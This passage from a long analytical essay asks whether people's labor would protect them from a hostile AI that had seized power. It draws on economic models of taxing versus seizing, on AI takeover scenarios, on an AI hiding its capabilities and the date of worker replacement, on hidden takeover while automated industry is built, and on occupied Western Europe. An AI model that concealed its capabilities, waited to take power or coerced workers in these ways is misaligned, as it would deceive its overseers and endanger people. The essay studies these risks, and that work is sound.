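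Testing the claim about poor work requires figures on output per hour, breakdowns and rejected parts, because attendance records show only who turned up. If occupied factories produced complicated goods about as efficiently as before, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Low output would not be enough to establish it, since hunger, bombing and coal shortages also reduce production. A better test would compare different jobs under similar shortages. If unwilling workers are a particular problem for complex industry, efficiency should have fallen further in precision engineering than in digging ditches. The comparison would have to cover several years, because neglected maintenance can take a long time to cause a breakdown.

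Occupied factories are weaker evidence about labor directed by an AI, because no foreman in 1942 could speak into every worker's ear at once. If experiments showed that novices following an AI's spoken instructions could repair unfamiliar machines as well as trained technicians, unwritten knowledge would protect skilled crews much less. But the novices would be volunteers trying to do the job well, so the results might not apply to unwilling workers.

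## The case that labor gives people bargaining power

If a crew is hard to replace and works badly when it has nothing to gain, a hostile AI may have a selfish reason to treat it well. The economist Henry Thompson (2026) builds a series of models on this idea in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. The AI in his models wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare, so it is close to the openly hostile AI that the power-station crew faces. Even so, Thompson thinks it would take everything only if people could not punish or escape it and it cared little about the future.

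In his example, the AI makes paper clips and needs zinc, which people own. He starts with people in a fairly strong position and then weakens it step by step.

### Punishment and escape

At first, people have a government that can punish theft with fines, limits on electricity and computing power, or disconnection from the internet. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but it would rather buy it than be punished, so it buys if it believes people would carry out the punishment. They would do so only if punishing the AI harmed them less than putting up with the theft.

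An AI that had overthrown the government would have escaped most of these penalties. Power-station workers could still cut off its electricity. But if the hospital lost power too, the punishment might hurt people more than the theft did, and the AI would have little reason to believe the workers would carry out the threat.

Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. An AI that seized everything would gain a lot in the first year and much less afterwards, so a patient AI takes only as much as it can without driving people away. This competition might protect programmers, who can work anywhere. It would do less for a power-station crew, whose plant cannot move, and nothing for anyone if the AIs agreed to send refugees back.

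### Taxing or seizing

For the case where a single AI rules and nobody can leave, Thompson relies on an argument about human rulers. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson asked why people in 1920s China apparently preferred a warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily year after year, to roving bandits who robbed them and left. He argued that people produce very little if bandits will take it all. A warlord who stays can collect more over time by leaving people part of what they make, and he has reason to keep other robbers away. Olson called this stake in a society's output an *encompassing interest*.

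Olson compared such a ruler, who acts out of self-interest, to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. Olson expected him to raise taxes until any further increase would shrink output so much that he collected less.

Thompson's AI makes a similar choice between taxing and seizing. At the power station, taxing might mean taking most of the electricity while leaving the crew enough food, heat and spare parts to keep the plant in order. Seizing would mean taking those as well, after which the crew would have little reason to look after the turbines. The choice depends on four numbers:

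- *S*, the gain from seizing everything now
- *T*, the yearly gain from taxing
- *s*, the yearly gain after a seizure has ruined production
- *d*, the weight the AI gives to next year's gains compared with this year's, between 0 and 1

Adding up all future years, with each year counting *d* times as much as the one before, gives:

- taxing forever: *T* / (1 − *d*)
- seizing now: *S* + *ds* / (1 − *d*)

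Taxing is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose the AI can either seize *S* = 100 this year or tax *T* = 40, and seizing leaves only *s* = 10 to take in each later year. Seizing now brings in an extra 60 this year but reduces what the AI could seize next year from 100 to 10, a loss of 90. If the AI values a unit received next year at *d* units today, it holds back when 90*d* is at least 60, which means *d* is at least about 0.67. With *d* = 0.95, taxing forever is worth 800 and seizing now is worth 290.

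Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers favor designing AIs to care only about the short term so that they seek less power, but Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more rapacious.

But an AI that expected to run for centuries might still doubt that it would hold a particular power station next winter. Olson noted that when war makes a ruler unsure of keeping a territory, he has more reason to plunder it, even if he expects to rule somewhere else. An AI might also care about more than output. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's ruler behaves much like a profit maximizer, whereas Stalin and Mao did not. An AI might accept a large loss of production to get rid of people who could threaten it.

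### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest setting, the AI has only one chance to take anything from people, so it has no reason to take less in order to protect future taxes. People respond by producing only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more, it has to pay first and wait for people to produce it.

Suppose a deal with people would bring the AI a gain of 50 on delivery, while leaving them alone would bring it 30 now. The AI pays in advance if it values a gain on delivery at least 60 percent as much as the same gain today. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they go on living at subsistence.

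Thompson took this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which uses the reports of about 20 European travelers to study trade in west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, went inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax to sell to exporters on the coast. They controlled the supply of guns and could often have robbed the villages they visited, so villagers kept little in store and left rubber in the forest until a trader had paid for it.

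The villagers took payment in goods they would soon use up, such as alcohol, tobacco and cloth, so that the traders could not come back and steal them. Owing rubber to the traders also protected the villagers, since a trader waiting for rubber wanted the people who owed it to stay alive. By the end of the century, producers in the interior were exporting nearly $4 million worth of goods a year through Angola.

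The method worked badly against raiders who wanted slaves, because villagers could leave goods in the forest until someone paid, but raiders could still seize the villagers. Leeson found few mentions of such credit in the first half of the century and many in the second half, as the slave trade declined. Like the slave raiders, an AI that needs a turbine fitter can seize her. It cannot seize a repair she has not yet made, but it may be able to force her to make it.

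Leeson also recognized that a caravan without competitors could have given villagers barely more in return than they needed to survive. A single AI ruling a whole country would also have no competitors, so the power-station crew might get its food in advance but very little of it.

### If machines might replace the workers

Thompson's taxing model assumes that the AI will always want what people produce. A simple extension drops this assumption. Suppose there is a chance *q* each year that machines replace the workers, and that after this the AI gains nothing from people's output, however it treated them before. The AI then cares about next year's output only if it still needs workers, so *d* becomes *d*(1 − *q*), and taxing is better when:

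*d*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With the same numbers as before and *d* = 0.95, taxing holds only while *q* is below about 0.30 per year, which corresponds to an average wait of a little over three years. For a less patient AI with *d* = 0.75, the limit is about 0.11, or an average wait of nine years. The crew's safety therefore depends heavily on how soon the AI expects to do without the crew.

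The result also depends on what the AI could still take after replacement. If people's food, fuel and equipment would still be just as valuable to it then, it could tax now and seize later. Seizing this year brings *S* now and *s* next year. Taxing this year and seizing next year brings *T* now and *S* next year. The AI does better by waiting when *d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, which is Thompson's original condition, without *q*. Such an AI would have no reason to seize sooner, but people would still lose everything in the end.

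A known replacement date is worse than an uncertain one, because workers can prepare for it. Suppose everyone knows that machines will take over at the end of year five. In year five, the AI has no later output to protect, so it seizes everything. The workers foresee this, so in year four they do not overhaul turbines or train apprentices, since the AI would take whatever they gained. Year five will therefore yield only about 10 whatever the AI does in year four, so the AI has no reason to wait and seizes everything in year four. The workers foresee that too and stop investing in year three, and the same reasoning leads back to year one.

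If the date is uncertain, this reasoning has no final year to start from. With a 10 percent chance of replacement each year, an overhaul that brings benefits next year is probably still worth doing.

Real people do not usually reason this strictly. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) notes that players in experiments cooperate a good deal even when they know the number of rounds, though less toward the end. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes one explanation, which is that a player may suspect the other of not being perfectly calculating. In a long enough game, even a small suspicion can make cooperation worthwhile. A crew might therefore keep overhauling turbines for several years in the hope that the AI will behave better than the model predicts. People who feel certain that it is hostile would have less of this hope.

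The AI would have good reason to hide the date when robots could replace the crew. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Aydin Mohseni, 2026) shows that if people would halt an AI once they recognized that it was highly capable, the AI can gain by appearing less capable than it is. The crew might not learn that robots could run the station until the robots arrived.

### If force keeps output up

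In Thompson's model, taxing people yields more than robbing them because robbed people produce much less. He argues that they lose their incentive to work and that the seizure itself may destroy equipment or kill workers. But a ruler could keep robbed people working by threatening to shoot or starve them.

In the formula, effective force raises *s*, the yearly gain after a seizure. If *s* rises from 10 to 30, the AI will tax only if *d* is at least 0.86. If *s* reaches 40, seizing is always better, because the AI can take everything now and still collect as much each year as it would by taxing. These figures have to allow for the cost of human or machine guards.

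Poor work therefore gives workers bargaining power even if nobody plans it as a protest. If carelessness is harder to spot in fitting than in digging, so that unwilling fitters do much worse work than unwilling diggers, *s* is lower at the power station than in a ditch, and the AI has more reason to treat the fitters well. Evidence that occupiers gave better food and pay to skilled workers they could not easily replace would support Thompson's argument, while evidence that starving prisoners did skilled work efficiently for years would count heavily against it.

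Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people. He argues that a patient owner would still provide food, health care and education if these increased what it could extract over time. This may be true for a worker in her thirties, but this motive gives the AI no direct reason to feed a retired worker or treat a dying patient. It might still do so if their relatives would otherwise stop working.

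### Who can withhold work

Thompson treats humanity as a single player. This matters little when the AI chooses between taxing and seizing, because people who have lost everything each work less without having to coordinate. It matters much more when people demand payment in advance, because if one group refuses to work until the AI pays, another may offer to do it for less.

Olson himself doubted that large groups could overcome the collective action problem and resist a ruler together. He thought this explained why determined autocrats can survive while inflicting terrible suffering.

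Mohseni finds that if the AI can buy the same thing from several identical groups of workers, they undercut one another until each is no better off than it would be without a deal, however badly the AI needs what they sell. If two power stations could each supply the data center, for example, and one crew demanded more food, the AI could turn to the other crew. The crews could get more by bargaining together, and so could a single crew at the only station within reach.

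A small group's bargaining power may not help anyone else. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. The group does well until the AI is almost independent of people, while everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier. A crew with the only working turbines might secure good rations for itself while the rest of the city went hungry.

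Being necessary also doesn't guarantee good terms. In Mohseni's model, an AI that could produce 80 percent as much without people would never give up more than 20 percent of the available resources to keep their help. If people needed 25 percent to live as well as they did before AI, they couldn't get it by being useful. An AI in a strong bargaining position might offer only enough to keep them working, even if it depended on them completely. The model is simplified, with two sides and one divisible resource, but it shows why dependence alone is a poor measure of what workers could win.

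### Promises the AI could break

Payment in advance lets the crew collect each month's food before doing that month's work. It cannot secure good treatment after the crew is replaced, because the AI could provide that only when it no longer needed them. Olson observed that nobody can enforce an autocrat's promises, since an autocrat can overrule any judge.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein adds that bargains are hard to trust when one side keeps growing stronger. Both sides may prefer a deal to a war today, but people can expect the AI to demand new terms once it is stronger. Goldstein considers only AIs with roughly human power. He thinks a vastly stronger AI would have as little need to bargain as a person stepping on an anthill.

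Workers in a robot factory would face this problem most directly, because every robot they built would weaken their position. Mohseni finds that people who can still stop the transition should do so whenever they expect later terms to be worse for them than the present ones. Both sides may lose as a result, since both might have benefited from continuing under a promise that the AI could not break. He thinks such a commitment is most likely to work if people obtain it while they still have leverage. A robot-factory crew would probably need to act before most of the robots were finished.

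Some researchers are more hopeful about promises. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that AIs may be much better than people at making credible commitments, for example by copying themselves and letting others inspect the copies. The power-station crew would need to know that the copy was genuine and have experts and tools that the AI had not tampered with. An openly hostile AI would have little reason to leave them such experts or tools.

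The same ability could make threats more believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to bind themselves could use that ability for extortion. An AI that could prove it would spare the crew after replacing it could also prove that it would cut off a district if the crew went on strike.

### Survival after replacement

A self-sufficient AI would have no economic use for human workers, but it might still want the land and energy that people need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to meet basic needs. Thompson suggests that people might bribe such an AI to limit the harm it does. It is hard to see what they could offer if the AI could make everything it wanted more cheaply than they could.

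In his Redwood Research notes on deaths after a takeover, Ryan Greenblatt considers what an AI with effectively all power would do with people. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent. If the AI had no reason to keep people alive, he expects they would all die. But he thinks saving them would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, a loss of less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

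An AI might accept that loss if it cared even slightly about people, or if it expected a reward from someone else who did, such as an alien civilization it might meet later. None of these reasons depends on human labor. An AI could also act on them and still leave people in conditions most would hate, such as living in shelters on a planet whose oceans had boiled away.

In the online discussion of the Redwood Research notes, one reader objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a slight amount on it. Someone who likes apples a little but peaches far more may buy only peaches. Greenblatt replied that he meant a real willingness to give up a small amount of resources, which he thought an AI could plausibly have. He later estimated a chance of about 35 percent that an AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to spend even a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping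 people alive. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25 percent to about 35 percent. He describes the subject as very speculative, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

His argument, like Thompson's, holds only if the AI is patient. An AI that strongly objected to a month's delay might not wait for people to reach the shelters. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would be more willing to make deals with people before it took over, while it could still lose.

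## How many workers an AI would need, and for how long

How an AI treats its workers depends partly on when it expects to replace them. The number it needs until then determines which historical evidence is relevant to whether people would work for it. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers must rely on the ordinary staff of whole industries, including people who hate it, so the best evidence is how entire populations behaved under occupation. If it needs only five thousand, it could look for them among admirers, prisoners and people who will do anything for money.

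An AI might be in power at either stage. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it "while still depending on humans for key physical tasks".

### From the power station to the chip factory

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, examined a scenario in which an AI kills everyone on Earth in the same second. He argued that the AI would probably destroy itself too, because it would depend on people to run the grid, replace broken parts and make chips. An AI that ruled people instead of killing them would need the same work done, but losing some workers would harm it much sooner than losing others.

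An AI would need grid operators and power-station crews most urgently. Without them, a large grid would probably fail within days, and a data center would then have only its backup supply. Fuel workers would come next, and how soon depends on the fuel. A gas-fired station usually burns gas as the pipeline delivers it, a coal station may have several weeks' supply in its yard, and a nuclear plant commonly runs for 18 months or more between refuelings. Repair crews can work from a store of spare parts for a while, even if the factories that make the parts have closed. But manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a replacement can take more than a year to arrive.

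Chips wear out more slowly. Heninger puts the working life of GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, at five to seven years. If they last six years and their ages are evenly spread, a sixth of the original stock would fail each year after deliveries stopped, and half would be gone after three years. An AI that had been expanding quickly would have mostly new chips, so it would lose them later.

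Chip factories depend on what Heninger describes as one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few firms can do each step, and they are in different parts of the world. A single Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Before that step, other people have to mine very pure quartz and turn it into wafers.

The workers who could hurt an AI fastest are easier to replace than some whose absence would matter only later. A power-station crew could cut off a data center in minutes, but most countries have other people who know how to run a power station. Very few people could take over from the engineers at a leading chip factory, but losing them might not harm an AI much for a year or two.

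Heninger considered whether an AI could learn to do all this work. He thought it might, but it would have to practice first or risk its future on skills it had never used. People would notice an AI practicing chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its intentions. He also thought it possible that an AI could enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learned their jobs, which is close to what an openly hostile AI would have to do. But the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, which he thought would be much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

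His argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI that did not care about its own future might kill people anyway, as some people do before killing themselves.

### Starting again from a solar panel

One reader of Heninger's essay complained that he had not tried to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so had missed obvious ways around them. Steven Byrnes proposed a workaround in a separate online discussion. He imagined that everyone had died and a single AI remained, about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It ran on one chip connected to a solar panel, and it controlled two robots remotely.

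The robots would search houses and data centers for more chips and solar panels, and each new set would run another copy of the AI. They would also build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes noted that students had built crude robots for about $20,000 that could vacuum and cook a meal. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and he thought that carefully kept GPUs could last for decades, several times Heninger's figure. Eventually the copies could make new chips with electron-beam machines, which are much easier to build than today's best lithography machines. They are very slow, but an AI with plenty of time could fill enormous warehouses with them.

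His critic replied that the power generators would break down within weeks or months, leaving the AI without electricity. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. The critic had missed this and agreed that, with solar power, the AI could rebuild its supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. Byrnes had already granted that the copies would need a long time before they could run a chip industry. They did not settle whether the first dangerous AI systems would be small enough to run this way, because the critic expected them to need far more computing power than Byrnes expected.

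Shulman described a better-equipped version to Patel, in which isolated sites held enough machinery to rebuild industry after a war. He said that with current technology, such a site would have to be very large.

If Byrnes is right, an AI that had prepared a few of these refuges might survive a strike by every power worker on Earth. The AI would still lose nearly all its computing power and perhaps decades of growth, a serious threat if it had rivals or needed to act quickly. Its refuges would also be less safe than in his example, where nobody was left alive to smash the solar panels.

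### Tens of millions of particular people

In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems could not keep going without tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Neither had calculated the number, and Cotra said she would like someone to map the whole chain and count how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how fast the number of workers an AI needs would fall. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen. He bases this partly on delivery robots he saw in Virginia. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later they had not, although he knew of no major technical obstacle.

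Self-sufficiency also depends on what people have handed over to the AI. Cotra points out that an AI able to run a power plant would still be in trouble without people if they had kept the maintenance for themselves. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she notes that removing all human workers from any major industry would still reduce its output to zero, however many machines it has. She uses *adequacy* for the point at which the machines could produce anything at all by themselves, and *parity* for the later point at which losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people would. An AI that had only just reached adequacy could survive a general strike, but it would lose most of its production. Workers would therefore keep some bargaining power even after the AI could survive without them.

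Tens of millions is a small share of the world's workers. The International Labour Organization projects that unemployment will stay at about 4.9 percent in 2026, or 186 million people (Lennon 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*). That implies a labor force of about 3.8 billion, of whom 3.6 billion have work. If an AI needed 30 million workers, that would be about 0.8 percent of the people with work, or one in 120.

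The AI could have enough supporters in total and still lack the people who know its power stations, mines and factories. Rings put the occupiers' committed supporters at fewer than two percent of the population on average. Even one percent of the world's workers would be 36 million people, but most of them would be doing other jobs, and a crew of 100 operators would include only about one.

An average rate of compliance is therefore a poor guide to whether the AI would get what it needs. The station in the earlier example can run with 60 of its 100 operators. If each operator at every such station has an 80 percent chance of turning up, independently of the others, practically every station will have enough. The average is also 80 percent if four crews in five turn up in full and the rest stay home, but then one station in five stops.

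Long supply chains make the difference larger. Suppose a chip must pass through ten factories, each the only one of its kind and each with an 80 percent chance of staying open. The chance that all ten stay open is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If the AI has two interchangeable factories for each step, the chance that at least one of each pair stays open is 96 percent, and the chance for the whole chain rises to about 66 percent. An AI that expected some factories to close would therefore want spare factories as much as obedient workers.

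### Hands without training

Directed labor would help with this problem because the AI could use willing people wherever it found them. It could take one supporter from each of 60 workplaces and send all 60 to the power station.

Shulman explained why this might work in the first half of his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Even in an advanced factory, he said, workers spend only part of their time moving their hands and much of it looking at things and deciding what to change. If an AI did the looking and deciding, people would be valuable "for their hands" more than their heads. Kokotajlo made the same suggestion to Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, saying he expected an AI company to begin by paying millions of unskilled people to build things under an AI's direction, each "kind of like a 'moist robot'".

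*The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the institute Forethought, estimates that AI direction might make manual workers about twice as productive and organizations about three times as productive, and that twice as many people might do manual work. Together, these changes would increase physical output roughly tenfold. The paper also notes that workers who all follow an AI's instructions become easier to substitute for one another, which would make it harder for a crew to bargain. The estimate depends on people cooperating with the system, and Lee doubts that they would.

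Shulman thinks this stage would be short, because the workers would be building the robots that replace them. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and he thinks the same mass could make a billion human-sized robots. If a car weighs 1.5 tonnes, that allows a plausible 90 kilograms per robot. He thinks hands would probably be the scarcest part, since manufacturers make few robot hands and they are expensive.

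An AI can pass on only what it knows, and much of what skilled workers know is *tacit knowledge*, which nobody has written down and people learn by doing the job. Heninger points out that most skills take a long time to learn, even though nearly everyone has hands capable of the work. Lee suspects that tacit knowledge, more than buildings or equipment, makes Taiwan's chip factories hard to reproduce in the United States, though he says he does not know the industry well. If he is right, this knowledge is hard to acquire even for companies with money, manuals and willing staff.

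The AI could get this knowledge from the people who have it. If a fitter wore the headset while she repaired a turbine, the AI would have a recording of how an expert does it. After enough repairs, it might be able to coach someone new to the work through the next one, so a crew that complied for a year could make itself replaceable without noticing.

Cotra thinks a few thousand people might one day be enough, because millions of robots would do nearly all the physical work and people would do only what the robots couldn't. Lee thought this remaining work would be spread across too many places for a few thousand people to do. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, and someone else has to crawl under a building to connect it. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine, even if robots do 99 percent of the work there. Lee was unsure whether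 the total would be millions or hundreds of millions, but confident it would be more than thousands.

He added that an AI able to manage with only a thousand human bodies could probably manage with none, because it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them. If so, the AI might pass quickly through the stage at which a few thousand volunteers or captives would be enough.

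### Robots in late 2026

Cotra thinks that control software limits robots more than their bodies do. Lee worries more about the bodies, especially the hands, the batteries and the cost of repairs. A robot that has to go back to the factory for repairs every week is a poor replacement for a person.

If general-purpose AI models learned to control robots well, that would support Cotra's view that advances in general AI will carry over to robots. But success in a simulation would not resolve Lee's doubts, because simulated robot joints do not wear out.

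Google DeepMind tested its July 2026 model, Gemini Robotics 2, on real machines. With simple grippers, it succeeded in 74 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks such as picking up objects and inserting parts, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. On a humanoid with fingered hands, it unscrewed a light bulb 92 percent of the time but installed one only 36 percent of the time, and a repair crew has to be able to do both.

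A successor followed just over three months later, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as more dexterous and reliable. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right order with 96 percent success. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted or how many attempts it included.

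A success rate of 96 percent still leaves a lot for people to do. Suppose a robot makes 500 picks in an eight-hour shift and a person needs two minutes to sort out each failure. At 96 percent, the robot fails 20 times and takes up 40 minutes of someone's time, so one person can look after 12 robots. If robots like this took over all 30 million jobs, one for one, the AI would still need 2.5 million people. The number falls as the robots become more reliable:

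| Success rate | Failures per robot per shift | Robots per person | People still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 20 | 12 | 2.5 million |
| 99.6% | 2 | 120 | 250,000 |
| 99.992% | 0.04 | 6,000 | 5,000 |

The AI could get by with a few thousand people only if the robots failed no more than once in 12,500 picks. Lee recalls that the driverless-car company Waymo handled 99 percent of situations correctly about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. The calculation is also too favorable to the AI, because it assumes that one person can reach all 6,000 robots. If the robots are spread over several continents, as Lee's mine in Chile suggests, the AI needs many more people, most of them waiting for something to break.

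There are also too few robots. Forethought's researchers counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made. Going from 100,000 to 30 million takes a little over eight doublings. The researchers estimate that robots able to build more robots might double in number in about a year, so reaching 30 million would take about eight years. The world's stock of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double, and at that rate reaching 30 million would take 49 years. These figures are close to Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty, although neither of them reached a forecast this way. Much of their disagreement is about whether robots will start to speed up their own production.

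Location matters for robots as well as for workers. Many available robot bodies come from China, and the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The robot factories might therefore be outside the country where an AI seized power.

### Waiting until the number is zero

An AI that took power openly at the end of 2026 would need something like Cotra's figure of tens of millions of workers, so a prudent one would wait. Patel asked Shulman whether the AIs' reliance on complex global supply chains would make them easy to disrupt. Shulman thought this reliance would help people only a little in a hidden takeover, which he called the "central case", because the same supply chains would be building fully automated industry for the AIs. People might discover the takeover only when a largely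 automated military disobeyed an order. By then the AI would need no human workers, and people would have had no chance to refuse to work for it.

An AI's need for practice, which Heninger raises, would not protect people in this case. An AI would find it hard to run a chip factory in secret, but it would not need secrecy if the factory's owners had asked it to run the place. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as fast as they can, because doing so is profitable. The AI would then practice openly, and the companies would pay for it. Shulman thinks the supply chain is mainly valuable because governments could use it earlier, to regulate AI development before any AI was in a position to wait.

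Waiting is less attractive the longer it takes. An AI might have to stay hidden for less than ten years on Cotra's forecast and for fifty on Lee's, with a risk each year that people would discover it or a newer system would replace it. Slow progress in robotics would therefore make it more likely that an AI still needed workers when it seized power.

An AI could also reveal its hostility too early. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody can tell how essential the few remaining people are. The AI might not be able to tell either. It could wrongly conclude that it no longer needed anyone, and discover only after revealing itself that its robots were wearing out faster than its factories could replace them. It would then have to ask for help from technicians who had just learned that it was hostile.

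## Work and government in occupied Western Europe, 1940–1944

In France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark, Germany depended on the work of millions of people who did not want it there. Most people who obeyed could expect to survive, though Jews could not, whatever they did. The historian Hein Klemann, in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), puts non-Jewish civilian deaths at 0.6 percent of the prewar population in Western Europe and 6.7 percent in Poland, the Baltic states and the occupied Soviet Union. The western countries therefore show how much cooperation an enemy can get from people who have little reason to think it will kill them.

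### Paying for the occupation

German troops looted on a large scale in 1940. After that, Germany mostly bought what it wanted in France and made the French pay for it. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) explains how. Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the upkeep of the occupying army, far more than the troops cost. The Banque de France, the central bank, credited the money to a German account, and German agencies spent it on French goods, from small arms to aircraft. Arnoult, a French finance inspector, later said that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us".

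A worker who built trucks for the German army got her wages in francs from a French employer. She paid for the occupation indirectly. The French government covered 30 percent of the cost through taxes and 36 percent by borrowing, and it created money for the rest, while wages fell far behind prices. An AI that controlled a central bank could pay a power-station crew in the same way, and their pay would look much the same as before.

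Occhino and colleagues compare the payments with France's GDP, the value of everything the country produced in a year. Official GDP figures miss much of the black market, which White says in *The Long Shadow of Vichy* may have been worth as much as 15 to 20 percent of GDP. The last column below adds 20 percent to GDP to show how much the black market could change the comparison.

| Year | Payments (billion francs) | Share of recorded GDP | Share if GDP was 20% higher |
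|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% | 16% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% | 31% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% | 31% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% | 46% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% | 23% |

The shares for 1940 and 1944 look low mainly because the occupation lasted only part of each year. If French output was spread evenly over each year, the payments came to about 39 percent of recorded GDP in the second half of 1940 and about 42 percent in the first eight months of 1944. Germany therefore took more than a third of recorded output from the start, and more than half in 1943.

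Over the whole occupation, the payments added up to 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP, or 147 percent including looted goods. After losing to Prussia in 1871, France had paid 25 percent of a year's GDP. In a later version of their study, summarized in The Wilson Quarterly (2008), Occhino and colleagues concluded that the wartime payments probably represented the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

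Other countries paid more per person, however. Klemann puts contributions up to the end of 1944 at 955 Reichsmarks per head in France, 1,667 in the Netherlands and 2,379 in Norway. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) also found higher rates of exploitation in the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway than in France, although France supplied about half of what Germany got from the occupied west. The Norwegian figure is high partly because Germany stationed hundreds of thousands of troops in a country of three million people. Even so, the higher rates elsewhere make it hard to be sure that France had reached any limit.

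Before the war, the combined economies of occupied Western Europe were 86 percent as large as Germany's. Klemann estimates that they covered about 18 percent of the cost of Germany's war, excluding booty and forced labor, and would have covered around 40 percent if Germany had exploited them in proportion to their size. An unwilling population therefore gave Germany a little under half of what a fully mobilized one might have provided. This is close to Liberman's rule of thumb that a conquered industrial country is worth at least half as much as a committed ally. An AI that mainly needed to keep its machines running might manage very well with half the output of a fully mobilized population.

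### What the money figures can prove

Germany set many of the terms behind these figures. In May 1940 it fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the Reichsmark. The economic historian Alan Milward calculated that this overvalued the mark by 50 to 63 percent, depending on which earlier rates are used for comparison. French goods were therefore very cheap for German buyers.

The exchange rate does not affect the shares in the table, because the payments and French GDP are both in francs, but it matters a great deal when historians compare countries in marks. Klemann's figure for France implies a total of about 40 billion marks, close to the 43 billion from converting all the payments at 20 francs to the mark. At 13.3 francs, which removes a 50 percent overvaluation of the mark, the same payments come to about 65 billion marks, and the French contribution per head would be almost as high as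 the Dutch one. Adjusting for wartime inflation, however, would lower the value of the later French payments, since a franc bought less in 1943 than in 1940. Figures like these do not establish that the French worked less willingly than the Dutch.

Older estimates have worse problems. The online article *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy* (2019) traces many of them to Kurt Hunscha, an economist at Dresdner Bank. His trade figures leave out the German army's purchases and anything that never entered Germany, such as the concrete that French companies poured for coastal defenses. At the Nuremberg trials, lawyers for Albert Speer, Hitler's munitions minister, used Hunscha's figures to play down how much Germany had taken. The figures still appeared in an academic book in 2018.

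Historians also disagree about what to count. Adam Tooze estimated that occupied Europe paid for 25 percent of Germany's war, while Götz Aly put it at 70 percent. Klemann estimates 28.6 percent for all of occupied Europe, including booty and forced labor, and considers Aly's work closer to journalism than to scholarship.

### A boom, then a decline

German orders for goods at first brought prosperity. Klemann finds that the western economies boomed from the last months of 1940 until the autumn of 1941, and that in 1941 they reached full employment for the first time since 1929. The first year and a half of occupation was the best in a decade for Dutch industry. Companies also invested in new plant and equipment, and the Netherlands had substantially more industrial capacity in 1945 than in 1940.

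Work in occupied Western Europe counts heavily against the idea that hostility alone makes people refuse to work or work badly. German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam in May 1940, and within months Dutch factories were busy filling German orders. Many of the workers had been unemployed, and a wage mattered to them whoever placed the order. Many also thought the war was over. White writes that most French officials and most of the public accepted the German victory as the start of a new European order. People have less reason to resist a ruler they expect to be permanent, and an AI that had just overthrown a government would probably look permanent too.

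From 1942 the western economies declined. In the Netherlands, legal economic activity fell by about a quarter during the occupation. Klemann estimates a fall of only 14 percent when clandestine production is included, with the lowest point in 1944, a year of famine. In France, legal activity fell by about half, though the French black market was relatively large.

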